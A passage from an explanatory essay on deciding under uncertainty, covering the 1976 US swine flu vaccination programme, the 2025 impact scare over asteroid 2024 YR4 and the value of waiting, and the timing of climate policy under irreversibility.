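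Sencer recommended the combined approach, which aimed to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. The memo called for monitoring complications, but its lists of drawbacks did not mention that the vaccine might injure people. One of its arguments against doing nothing was that the administration could tolerate "unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". That is a fair comparison of a false alarm with a miss, but it leaves out any harm from a false alarm other than wasted money.

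Lynn's staff added a page of doubts, noting that antibiotics, which did not exist in 1918, might save many patients, and that the health department's own epidemiologists called the probability of an epidemic "unknown". Mathews had heard the same word and taken it to mean that the probability was greater than zero. "Well, that's enough for action if you know in time," he told Neustadt and Fineberg. That standard would justify almost any programme against almost any danger. Mathews also thought that no politician could face voters after a pandemic and explain that the chance had been only 2% or 5%.

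Ford asked to hear from scientists outside the government. On 24 March he went round the table and asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. Nobody spoke when he invited objections, though one expert later regretted not having said that vaccination should wait until they were sure the threat was real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, with the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him.

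### Ten weeks of vaccination

The programme started late, partly because insurers would not cover the manufacturers against claims from the public. In August Congress passed a law that made the government bear most of that risk, and vaccinations began on 1 October.

Ten days later, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after getting their shots at the same clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, and some elderly people were bound to die soon after vaccination by coincidence. A CDC official estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. At that rate, if a million people of that age had a harmless injection, at least 100 would die within a day.

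The cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome were harder to explain as coincidence. In November a Minnesota doctor reported a case in a vaccinated patient. When the state's immunization officer called CDC, the doctor who answered showed no interest, but the officer searched the medical literature and found earlier reports of the syndrome after flu vaccination. By 14 December CDC knew of 54 recent cases in ten states, and 30 of those patients had received the vaccine in the month before their symptoms began. One official estimated that the syndrome was about four times as common as normal among vaccinated people.

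On 16 December the government suspended the programme. CDC's advisers had agreed that nobody could give informed consent to a risk of unknown size. There was also no pandemic to weigh against that risk. Apart from a few people infected by pigs, doctors had found a single case of swine flu that autumn, in Missouri.

Early estimates of the risk have held up fairly well. In January 1977 the advisers put it at one extra case for every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinations. Two recent reviews, *Vaccine Hesitancy* and *Lighting Strikes Twice*, give one in 100,000, or about 450 cases among 45 million people. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated one death per two million, or a little over 20 in all. The risk from later flu vaccines has been much lower. *Lighting Strikes Twice* reports one to three extra cases per million for the 2009 pandemic vaccine, and *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse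 events* finds that most estimates for modern flu vaccines are consistent with chance.

Trials before the programme had almost no chance of detecting the problem. Kilbourne, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, mentions one with 3,000 participants. At a risk of one in 100,000, a trial of that size has about a 3% chance of including even one extra case, so it would probably find none even if the danger were real.

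### What the odds justified

Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers, explained the group's reasoning with a four-cell table much like the cost-loss table. In his version, the public's health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. The other three outcomes were equally good. Acting can never be the wrong choice in such a table, because the table leaves out the cost of the programme and any harm from the vaccine.

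Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) supplied better figures, but they published them the day before vaccinations began. They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. Buying and giving the vaccine would cost about $1 for each person in the target population, or $213 million for the whole country. Experts thought that flu vaccines prevented 60 to 80% of cases, and in an August poll about half of Americans said they intended to get the shot. If a vaccine that is 70% effective reaches half the population, it prevents about 35% of the loss. Leaving out side effects, the action threshold is

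**213 / (0.35 × 6,000) ≈ 10%**

This falls within the range of the advisers' private estimates, 2% to 20%. An adviser at the top of the range had good reason to favour mass vaccination, and one at the bottom had good reason to oppose it. The advisers reached a consensus without learning that their estimates supported different decisions.

The threshold also depends on how many people get vaccinated. It would have been about 5% if everyone had taken the vaccine. About a fifth of the population did, which puts it near 25%. Schoenbaum and colleagues reached a compatible result with a more detailed analysis. They found that if the chance of an epidemic was 10%, offering the vaccine to everyone did not give the largest net benefit. A programme for people aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted.

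Counting deaths instead of dollars gives a different result. According to Sencer's memo, the pandemic of 1968–69 killed 14 of every 100,000 Americans. If the vaccine prevented 70% of such deaths, 100,000 vaccinations would save about ten lives in a similar pandemic. The same number of vaccinations would cause 0.05 deaths from Guillain-Barré syndrome, by Neustadt and Fineberg's estimate. Vaccination was therefore worthwhile, in terms of deaths alone, if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.5%. Counting every case of the syndrome as equal to a death would raise that threshold to about 10%. These figures are averages, and the threshold was higher for a healthy young adult, who was much less likely to die in an ordinary pandemic, than for a frail 80-year-old.

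Guillain-Barré syndrome is therefore a weak reason for calling the March decision wrong, even now that we know how common it was. It was a much better reason to stop in December, because after ten months without an outbreak a pandemic that winter was much less likely, and CDC did not yet know how large the vaccine's risk was.

Califano faced the choice again within two weeks of taking office. The ordinary A/Victoria flu had broken out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it came mixed with the swine flu vaccine. Nobody knew which of the two caused the syndrome, or whether both did. The possible side effect was the same as in December, but now there was an outbreak of a flu the mixture protected against. He released it for people at high risk because, if the flu spread, it would threaten them far more than the vaccine would.

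### Making the vaccine and giving it

Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism is that Sencer combined the decision to make a vaccine with the decision to use it. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilized eggs and had just finished the supply for the coming winter. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain that the companies would soon slaughter the roosters, after which production could not resume for several months. The government therefore had about two weeks to decide on production but could wait until the autumn to decide whether to vaccinate anyone. The memo presented the whole programme as "go or no go".

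Russell Alexander, another of the advisers, thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into healthy bodies, particularly 200 million of them. At the March meeting he asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. A reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered. A White House aide raised a similar idea and was told that jet travel would spread the flu too fast for that. Paul O'Neill, Lynn's deputy, saw no reason to make the president decide twice.

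CDC's staff had a serious argument against storing the vaccine, because it took two weeks to give protection, and in that time flu could spread through a city and travel on by air. Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination thirty years later. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that, with vaccine in hand, they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. The pace of vaccination in autumn 1976 does not settle whether they were right. Even in the busiest week reported, only 6.4 million people got the shot, far too few to protect the country in two months, but with no visible disease, people had less reason to hurry.

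The figures from the threshold can show how much the delay matters. Assume that half of the $213 million pays for making the vaccine and half for giving it. Storing it saves the second half unless the flu spreads, but late vaccination prevents less illness. If the delay loses a fifth of the protection, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

| Chance of a pandemic | No vaccine | Vaccinate everyone at once | Make it now, give it only if the flu spreads |
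|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | 291 | 195 |
| 10% | 600 | 603 | 549 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 993 | 992 |

At 10%, roughly where the other two options break even, storage is the cheapest. At 20% it ties with immediate vaccination, and any side effects would favor storage, because stored vaccine would cause them only if the flu arrived. But if the delay lost half of the protection, storage at 10% would cost $612 million, slightly more than either alternative. The choice therefore depended heavily on how fast the flu would spread and how fast clinics could vaccinate people. CDC's staff were right to raise this, but they dismissed storage because of it without estimating how much protection would be lost.

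Splitting a decision into stages helps only if people say beforehand what would move them from one stage to the next. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have tied mass vaccination to an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also suggest that officials could have listed every assumption behind the plan, including how many people would accept the shot and how long vaccination would take, so that others could check the list later.

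Without a trigger, months of good news had little effect on the plan. In the summer Ford's advisers told him, as they had in March, that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. They could have said the same given almost any evidence short of a pandemic. Sabin did change his mind about the next step, writing in November that the government had been right to go ahead in March but should now store the vaccine.

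Sencer and Millar defend the programme by arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact, but they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak deserves "serious question and debate". Their principle supports making the vaccine, which risked only money. It is less useful for deciding whether to inject it, because both vaccinating and waiting put lives at risk.

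### Blame for acting and blame for waiting

Within a week of the suspension, the New York Times published an article headlined "Swine Flu Fiasco". Outcome bias could explain much of the anger, since the programme had done harm and prevented no swine flu. People may also judge harm from an act more harshly than equal harm from a failure to act.

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested this in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but would itself kill some. A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10. Many people set a much lower limit, about five deaths on average. They treated a death from the vaccine as roughly twice as bad as a death from the flu.

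A low limit can have other explanations. Someone who doubts the stated figures may want a margin of safety, and participants in Connolly and Reb's *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* seemed to be avoiding regret rather than action. The 2022 meta-analysis by Yeung and colleagues found a stronger omission bias when people assigned blame than when they made decisions, which fits the events of 1976 quite well. Most of the officials who chose to vaccinate showed no reluctance to act, and the harsh judgments came afterwards.

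The law also treated the two kinds of harm differently. People injured by the vaccine could bring a claim, and the government had received 31 claims by the end of December. If officials had stored the vaccine and a pandemic had come, the deaths would have been hard to trace to any particular decision. Manufacturers and insurers therefore had strong reason to worry about a vaccine's side effects and much less reason to worry about its absence.

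Officials in March feared the opposite kind of blame, for failing to act. Two senior colleagues discussed with Sencer how a pandemic would look if the vaccine were sitting in a refrigerator. One of them said the public would take this to mean "they did nothing". For someone responsible for preventing disease, inaction can be harder to defend than action.

Football offers a well-known example of such a bias towards action. In *Action Bias Among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (2007), Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues examined 286 penalty kicks. Goalkeepers dived to one side 94% of the time, although they stopped about a third of the kicks when they stayed in the centre and only 13 or 14% when they dived. The researchers suggested that because diving is the norm, a goalkeeper feels worse about letting in a goal while standing still. The comparison is limited because goalkeepers stayed in the centre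 only about 18 times, and if they did so more often, kickers would soon aim for the corners.

Both biases make sense if people expect more blame or regret when they depart from what is normal in their position. Giving a healthy child a risky injection seems to need a special justification, and so does a goalkeeper's decision to stand still for a penalty kick. In March 1976, the memory of the 1918 flu and the habits of preventive medicine made vaccination the normal response. By December, there was no epidemic and some patients had developed paralysis, so continuing the vaccinations needed a defence. This account is plausible, but a single episode is not enough to test it.

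### Whether doing harm is worse than allowing it

Calling this preference a bias assumes that it is a mistake. Many philosophers think it reflects a real moral difference. Their view, the doctrine of doing and allowing, holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing equal harm. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, illustrate it with a case from Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide, but the only path is narrow and someone is stuck on it. Most people think the driver must not run that person over, even though the five will then die.

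Warren Quinn and other defenders of the doctrine explain this verdict by a person's authority over their own body. If others could kill someone whenever that would save more lives, that person's body would in effect be a resource for general use. The person on the path has a claim not to be run over, and the five people's claim to help does not extend to help that requires killing someone.

Vaccination differs from Foot's case in two ways that weaken the objection. The person who takes the risk also stands to benefit and can refuse. Both differences depend on honest information. The 1976 consent forms did not mention Guillain-Barré syndrome, because the officials who wrote them did not know of its link to the vaccine. Once they suspected it, the doctrine gave them a good reason to pause, even if vaccination still looked worthwhile on average.

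MacAskill and Mogensen argue that, because consequences are hard to foresee, anyone who applies the doctrine consistently should do as little as possible, which is absurd. They imagine enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone, with about equal chances, and whoever rolls them gains a dollar. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than failing to benefit should refuse to roll. Driving to the shops is similar, they argue, because it slightly delays other people. This changes when some of them conceive children and so which children are born, and those children will cause some deaths and prevent others.

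They discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including the view that such remote effects do not count. People who hold that view can still object to a side effect that a doctor has reason to expect from a particular injection. The argument is a stronger challenge to anyone who would reject a policy merely because it might do some unknown harm, since almost any policy might.

People who accept the doctrine can account for it in the threshold by multiplying the side harm by a weight. If a death from the vaccine counts ten times as much as a death from flu, the threshold measured by deaths rises from 0.5% to 5%. An adviser who put the chance of a pandemic at 20% would still favour vaccination, but one who put it at 2% would now oppose it.

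### Vaccines against H5N1

Officials have faced the same problem with later strains of flu. During the 2009 pandemic, Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009), in *Managing and reducing uncertainty in an emerging influenza pandemic*, described it as a choice between a small but nearly certain harm from intervening and an uncertain chance of much greater harm from not intervening.

The H5N1 bird flu virus has infected poultry, American dairy cattle and some of the people who work with them, and several governments have responded in stages. Finland began offering a vaccine in 2024 to workers who might catch the virus from animals. That December the UK Health Security Agency announced that it had bought more than five million doses to keep in case of a pandemic. Canada bought 500,000 doses in February 2025, made some available to the provinces for people at high risk of exposure and kept the rest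 in reserve. Each government had vaccine ready without committing to vaccinate its whole population.

The United States also held H5N1 vaccine in reserve. In January 2025 the health department awarded Moderna about $590 million to develop pandemic flu vaccines based on mRNA, which manufacturers can produce faster than vaccines grown in eggs. The next administration cancelled the award in May, citing doubts about the technology's safety. Those doubts would matter most when deciding whether to give people the vaccine. Cancelling its development also gave up some of the speed that makes it safer to wait before vaccinating.

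## Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the value of waiting

On 18 February 2025, NASA estimated a 3.1% chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, would hit the Earth in December 2032. Two weeks earlier, the group that advises space agencies on missions against asteroids had met and decided that it was too early to act. Within a week of NASA's estimate, the chance had fallen close to zero. This is weak evidence that waiting was right, because an asteroid with a 3% chance of impact will usually miss. A stronger argument for waiting is that the agencies could expect much better information within weeks and had almost eight years to use it.

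### From discovery to 3%

The ATLAS survey telescope in Chile photographed the asteroid, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024. It had passed the Earth two days earlier, at about twice the distance of the Moon, and was already fading. Its orbit takes almost exactly four years, so it would come back in 2028 and 2032. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reconstructs the response for NASA from interviews and some 900 emails. The main figures are NASA's:

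| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late December | 0.05% | Routine tracking |
| 21 January | 0.55% | Three orbit-calculation centres compared their methods |
| 27 January | 1% | Level 3 on the Torino scale |
| 29 January | 1.3% | Formal warning to the United Nations |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The peak |
| 20 February | Below 1% | |
| 23 February | Close to zero | Notices the next day that the danger had passed |

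The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could devastate a small area. No asteroid had reached that level since Apophis in 2004. In 2013 a much smaller object, about 20 metres wide, exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people.

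Space agencies had agreed in advance how to respond to different impact probabilities. When the probability reaches 1% for an object wider than 10 metres, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) alerts the United Nations. Its notice of 29 January was the first outside an exercise. IAWN then decided to issue another notice if the probability rose above 10%, the agreed threshold for planning on the ground, or fell below 1% (IAWN, 2025).

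The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which represents the space agencies, becomes active when an object wider than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Astronomers estimated at the time that 2024 YR4 was 40 to 90 metres wide. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that the group considered the case on 5 and 6 February and found it too early for immediate action. NASA reasoned that a concerted planning effort could wait until late April or May, when the asteroid would fade from view, "with little lost time". NASA also declined to publish a map of places the asteroid might hit, because the map would leave out the far larger region of space where the asteroid would pass safely.

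At least 63 observatories and other facilities contributed more than 500 observations, and astronomers used larger and larger telescopes as the asteroid faded. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap from 9 to 15 February, when the full Moon made the sky too bright. The observations that lowered the impact probability came in the second half of the month, mostly from some of the largest telescopes on Earth.

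### Why the estimate rose before it fell

After a few weeks of observations, 2024 YR4 still had a range of possible orbits. These put the asteroid somewhere along a thin line through space on 22 December 2032, and the Earth lay on that line. The chance of an impact was roughly the share of the line that the Earth covered. Better observations shortened the line, so the Earth covered a growing share of it for as long as it remained on the line. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explains the early rise in the estimated chance of an impact in this way.

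In a simplified example, suppose an asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on a line 1.64 million km long. The Earth's gravity pulls in asteroids that would otherwise narrowly miss, so the Earth in effect covers about 16,400 km of the line, and the chance of an impact is 1%. If the next observations rule out half of the line, there is an even chance that the Earth is in the remaining half, which raises the estimate to 2%, and an even chance that it is not, which lowers the estimate to zero. Another round takes 2% to either 4% or zero. An asteroid that is going to miss can therefore look more dangerous for several rounds before the estimate drops to zero.

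In the example, each update is equally likely to double the estimate or reduce it to zero. The average of 2% and zero is 1%, so a run of increases is no reason to expect more of them. An estimate of 1% has only a one in four chance of ever reaching 4%.

Astronomers could also simulate how future observations might change the impact probability. In his slides for IAWN's meeting on 4 February, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, Farnocchia (2025) forecast that it would probably fall below 0.1% but could pass 20% in the worst case. There was also some chance that it would still be significant when the asteroid became too faint to observe. The agencies therefore knew that waiting would probably settle the matter, and they knew roughly when that would happen.

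### What an open choice is worth

Suppose an impact would cause a loss of 100, in any unit of money, and a mission certain to prevent it costs 1. The action threshold is then 1%. At a 3% chance of impact, never acting has an expected cost of 3 and acting now costs 1, so an agency with only those two options should act now.

A decision-maker can also wait and decide later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), independently showed why this option has value. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Someone who compares only the average benefits of developing and preserving will develop too readily, because preserving the area now leaves people free to develop it after they have learned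 more. This is true even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

The asteroid example needs two periods. In the first, the agency either launches or waits. It then learns for certain whether the asteroid will hit, and in the second period it can still launch. If it waits, it will need the mission only 3% of the time:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never act | 0.03 × 100 = 3 |
| Act now | 1 |
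| Wait, and act only if the asteroid will hit | 0.03 × 1 = 0.03 |

Keeping the choice open saves 1 − 0.03, or 0.97, compared with acting now, and this saving is its option value. The agency should pay up to that amount, nearly the price of the mission, to find out where the asteroid is going. Information is worth less when the decision is easier. At a 50% chance of impact, certain knowledge would save only 0.5, because the agency might well need the mission anyway. At 0.1%, it would save about 0.1, because the expected loss is already small.

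Delay can also weaken the remedy. Let f be the chance that a mission launched in the second period fails. If the asteroid is going to hit, the agency pays 1 for the mission and, with probability f, also loses 100. Waiting then has an expected cost of

**0.03(1 + 100f)**

This is less than 1 as long as f is below 0.97/3, or about 32%. The same calculation for other probabilities gives these limits:

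| Chance of impact | Waiting is better than acting now if the chance that delay ruins the mission is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 3% | 32% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 1% |

The agency can accept some risky delay when the danger is improbable, but hardly any when it is likely. This is a good reason to have several alert thresholds, with more demanding responses at the higher ones.

In February 2025, waiting until May would have used up about three of the 94 months before the possible impact. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found many launch windows. A three-month delay seems very unlikely to have ruined a third of otherwise successful missions, so on these invented costs the agencies were right not to start building. The case for postponing formal planning is weaker, since plans cost little and shorten the work if the news is bad. SMPAG's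 own threshold had arguably been reached, although it was guidance, not a binding rule. Engineers at NASA and elsewhere did begin studying missions informally.

Waiting until 2028 would have been much riskier. After the spring of 2025, telescopes on the ground would not see the asteroid again until June 2028, four and a half years before the possible impact date. *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) states that a spacecraft that can match speeds with an asteroid usually takes at least five years to build. If the chance of impact had still been 3% in May, the same argument that justified waiting in February might have justified starting work at once.

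### When "wait for more evidence" fails

Waiting is rational when new information will arrive, that information could change the choice, and the remedy will still work after the delay. People who ask for more evidence often assume these conditions hold without checking.

Suppose the question will be settled before the second period with only probability q. Otherwise, the agency has to launch a less reliable mission without knowing the answer. The expected cost of waiting is then 1 + 3f − 0.97q, provided f is below two-thirds; above that, a blind launch is not worthwhile. Waiting is better than acting now only if 0.97q is greater than 3f. If delay adds a 10% chance of failure, the chance of getting an answer must be above 31%. If there is no chance of an answer, waiting is worse whenever delay makes the mission any less reliable.

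Waiting was less certain to show whether 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth than it may now seem. The Arecibo radio telescope, whose radar would probably have settled the matter early, had collapsed in 2020, and the Hubble telescope could not point at the asteroid. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026), by de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, considers an asteroid on the same orbit but only 10 metres wide. It would have become too faint for telescopes on the ground in early February, while its chance of hitting the Earth was above 1%, so waiting longer would not have let those telescopes rule out an impact. An object that small would seldom justify a mission, but the same problem could arise with a larger one on an orbit that made it harder to observe.

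Sometimes the information needed is already in old images. The Apophis alert of 2004 lasted only a few days because astronomers found the asteroid in images taken three months before its discovery. Astronomers also searched old images for 2024 YR4, but they rejected doubtful sightings because a wrong one could have distorted the calculated orbit. *2024 YR4* (2026) later identified a possible sighting from 2016.

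Information that arrives on time is still useless for a decision if every possible result leads to the same choice. If the agency should launch at any estimate above 1%, a study that could only move the estimate from 3% to 2% or 4% is not worth waiting for. Information also adds little if people will soon learn the same thing anyway. In early February, ESA asked whether NASA's Lucy spacecraft, on its way to asteroids near Jupiter's orbit, could photograph 2024 YR4. The images might have made the estimate of the asteroid's orbit ten times more precise, at considerable cost and risk to Lucy's own mission. Telescopes on the ground could achieve the same precision within a month, so nobody made a formal request.

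A remedy can become unavailable while people are still collecting evidence. With asteroids, the deadline for acting comes years before the impact, as engineers found when they considered how to protect the Moon from 2024 YR4.

### The chance of hitting the Moon

Further observations shortened the line of possible positions until it no longer included the Earth, though it still included the Moon. By the time the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025, its chance of hitting the Moon in December 2032 had risen to about 4%. By the same geometry as before, the asteroid's most likely position was 269,000 km from the Earth along the line, with a standard error of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if its position fell within a strip 2,628 km long, centred about 10,000 km from the most likely position. A bell curve with those figures puts about 4% of the probability inside the strip.

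Such an impact could throw up enough debris to raise the number of tiny meteoroids in low Earth orbit to as much as 1,000 times the normal level for a few days. This would threaten satellites and astronauts, but it would not endanger people on the ground.

Barbee and colleagues worked out which missions would remain possible as time passed. The asteroid would be easiest to deflect in November 2028, when a change in speed of 0.11 centimetres per second would be enough if it were heading for the middle of the Moon. About 50 days before impact, the change needed would be 155 centimetres per second. A change of more than about 0.34 centimetres per second could break up an asteroid of the most likely mass, so a gentle deflection would stop being safe at the end of November 2029. The spacecraft that could deliver a nuclear device for such a deflection would have to launch in late 2028, which left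 too little time to build the spacecraft.

Other methods remained available longer. A spacecraft that smashed the asteroid into small, scattered pieces could launch as late as April 2032, and one that broke it up with a nuclear explosion could launch as late as October 2031. Waiting would therefore have ruled out the gentler methods before the more violent ones.

The James Webb Space Telescope offered a chance to learn more about the asteroid before 2028. In August 2025, Barbee and colleagues expected the telescope to try to observe it in February 2026, but they thought the attempt might fail and that even a success would probably not settle the matter. Two of their three example plans required work on spacecraft to begin in late 2025. The third omitted an early scouting flight and relied on a nuclear device, but it might have allowed agencies to wait for the telescope's results before building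 anything.

The attempt went better than de Wit and colleagues had expected. They found the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was fainter than any near-Earth object astronomers had detected before. The new positions reduced the uncertainty by a factor of 32. They put the asteroid about 20,000 km outside the strip that led to the Moon, with a standard error of 720 km. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre. The observations also ruled out any impact with the Earth in the next hundred years. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) notes that most people had expected to wait until 2028 to see the asteroid again.

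An agency that had started building in late 2025 would have spent money on a mission it turned out not to need, though a visit to the asteroid would still have had scientific value. Starting early could still have been reasonable, because before the observation its planners had to weigh a few months of spending against losing some of their options by waiting.

### Waiting and doing nothing

On any day in February 2025, neither an agency that was waiting nor one that was ignoring the asteroid would have had a spacecraft under construction. In the two-period example, however, waiting has an expected cost of 0.03, while ignoring the asteroid has an expected cost of 3. The difference comes entirely from finding out whether the asteroid will hit and being able to respond.

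Preparation can make waiting worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. Suppose delay would leave a 40% chance of the mission failing. Waiting would then cost 0.03 × 41, or 1.23, so the agency should act now. But if it could spend 0.2 on designs and parts that cut the chance of failure to 10%, preparing and waiting would cost 0.2 + 0.33, or 0.53, about half as much as acting now. Storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976 would have been a way to prepare and wait. For missions to 2024 YR4, Barbee and colleagues suggested starting development with planned points at which it could be stopped, or designing spacecraft that could be sent elsewhere if the danger passed.

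Anyone who proposes to wait should be able to say who is collecting the evidence, when it will arrive, what result would lead to action, and whether the remedy will still be available by then. The agencies had reasonable answers in February 2025. They expected observations to continue into April, they had agreed what to do if the impact probability rose above 10% or fell below 1%, and a mission still had years to reach the asteroid. A council that postpones work on its dam "until we know more", without ordering an inspection or setting a date to decide, is doing nothing and should expect the consequences. Comparing action with waiting becomes harder when waiting itself does lasting damage, as it can with greenhouse gases.

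## Greenhouse gases and choices without agreed probabilities

The space agencies tracking 2024 YR4 lost very little by waiting a few weeks. Governments lose more by waiting to cut greenhouse gas emissions, because carbon dioxide keeps building up in the air and much of it stays there for centuries. But cutting emissions also has lasting consequences, since a country that closes a coal plant early cannot get its money back if the effects of warming turn out to be mild.

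Governments have faced this choice since at least 1992, when they adopted the United Nations climate convention. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level. The United States never ratified the protocol, which set no limits on developing countries' emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country sets its own target, with a shared aim of keeping warming well below 2°C. Some countries have cut their emissions since 1992, but the world's emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than half. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose from about 356 parts per million in 1992 to more than 420 in 2024. Throughout this period, people have disagreed about how likely severe damage is.

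### Sunk costs and lasting gases

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that climate policy involves two opposite kinds of irreversibility. Much of the money spent on cutting emissions is a sunk cost, meaning it can't be recovered, so a government that compares only average costs and benefits will tend to act too soon. The damage from emissions also lasts, so the same government will also tend to act too late. Delay and early cuts therefore both have option value, since delay lets a government avoid spending that may prove needless, while early cuts let it avoid emissions that may prove harmful.

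Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) compared the two effects in a model where people learn more about the damage before a second decision. The prospect of learning can justify either lower emissions or less investment in pollution control now. According to Pindyck's survey, the balance depends on how fast the gas decays, how fast the equipment wears out and how much good the cuts are likely to do. Kolstad's *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation*, also from 1996, used a version of DICE, William Nordhaus's climate-economy model. Only the sunk cost of abatement mattered, which favoured smaller early cuts, because warming built up so slowly that people could always correct a mistake by emitting slightly less later.

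Pindyck's own models also support waiting. In a numerical example from *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), a society emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year and can stop permanently for $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the pollutant decays annually. At a 4% annual discount rate, stopping now prevents damage worth $2.5 billion, a net gain of $500 million. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, stopping is worthwhile if each ton does more than $16 of damage a year.

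Pindyck then lets the damage per ton drift up or down at random, typically by about 20% a year. The option of stopping later is now worth $780 million, more than the gain from stopping at once, and the society should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton. If the typical drift is 40% a year, it should wait until the damage reaches about $60 a ton. These results depend on the assumptions that all the abatement costs are sunk, which Pindyck admits may be extreme, and that the damage per ton changes gradually, without sudden catastrophes.

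### When learning is a reason to act early

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when the prospect of better science is a reason to act sooner. In their model, people consume something that may be toxic, then receive new evidence before consuming more. The damage depends on their total consumption. Better evidence lets them match their later consumption more closely to the real danger. This makes them better off on average, so they worry less now. But it also makes their future less predictable, because the evidence may lead them to carry on freely or to stop almost completely. Prudent people respond to this uncertainty by consuming less now.

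The balance depends on how the value of consumption, v, changes as people consume more. Economists measure aversion to risk by A = −v″/v′, and prudence, the tendency to save more when the future is riskier, by P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues proved that for small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, better evidence to come justifies earlier prevention only if

**P > 2A**

In the most common family of value functions, relative risk aversion is a constant, γ. At consumption c, A is then γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition becomes γ < 1. Estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, and climate economists usually choose 1 or more. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel. Gollier and colleagues suggest this may be why Nordhaus and others, who set γ to 1, found that learning made little difference.

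They then added the assumption that nobody can remove the substance once it is there. In an example with γ at 0.5, the prospect of better evidence reduced early consumption from 10 to 4 without this assumption, and to less than 2 with it. With γ at 2, the irreversibility favoured consuming less while the other effects favoured consuming more, so the result could go either way. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich therefore concluded that the idea of keeping more flexibility under greater uncertainty has only "a weak economic basis".

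The possibility of a catastrophe can change these results. Pindyck's survey describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which a catastrophe could permanently reduce everyone's welfare to zero. In this model, people should pollute more while they can if pollution doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe, but less if the chance rises steeply enough with pollution. Pindyck found that studies that left out catastrophes gave some support to moving slowly, while studies that included them tended to support stricter cuts. But researchers had mostly assumed the catastrophe, with little evidence of how likely it was, and Pindyck thought the question remained open.

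More recent work tends to favour early action. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. It also concludes that, with realistic figures, the permanence of emissions usually matters more than sunk costs. It cites Pindyck's survey in support, although the survey's 2006 draft does not reach that conclusion.

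Scientists have been slow to narrow their estimates of warming. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. A government that waited in 1992 for a better estimate would have waited almost thirty years. It would have learned more about the cost of abatement, since solar power and batteries became about 85% cheaper during the 2010s. But some of that drop happened because manufacturers gained experience by supplying early buyers, so that part would have come later if everyone had waited.

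### Three rules for the same choice

Suppose a government can take drastic action, take moderate action or wait. It does not know whether the world is mild, meaning greenhouse gases do little harm, or severe. The invented costs below include abatement and climate damage. The figure of 100 for waiting in a severe world already allows for any damage that late action could still prevent.

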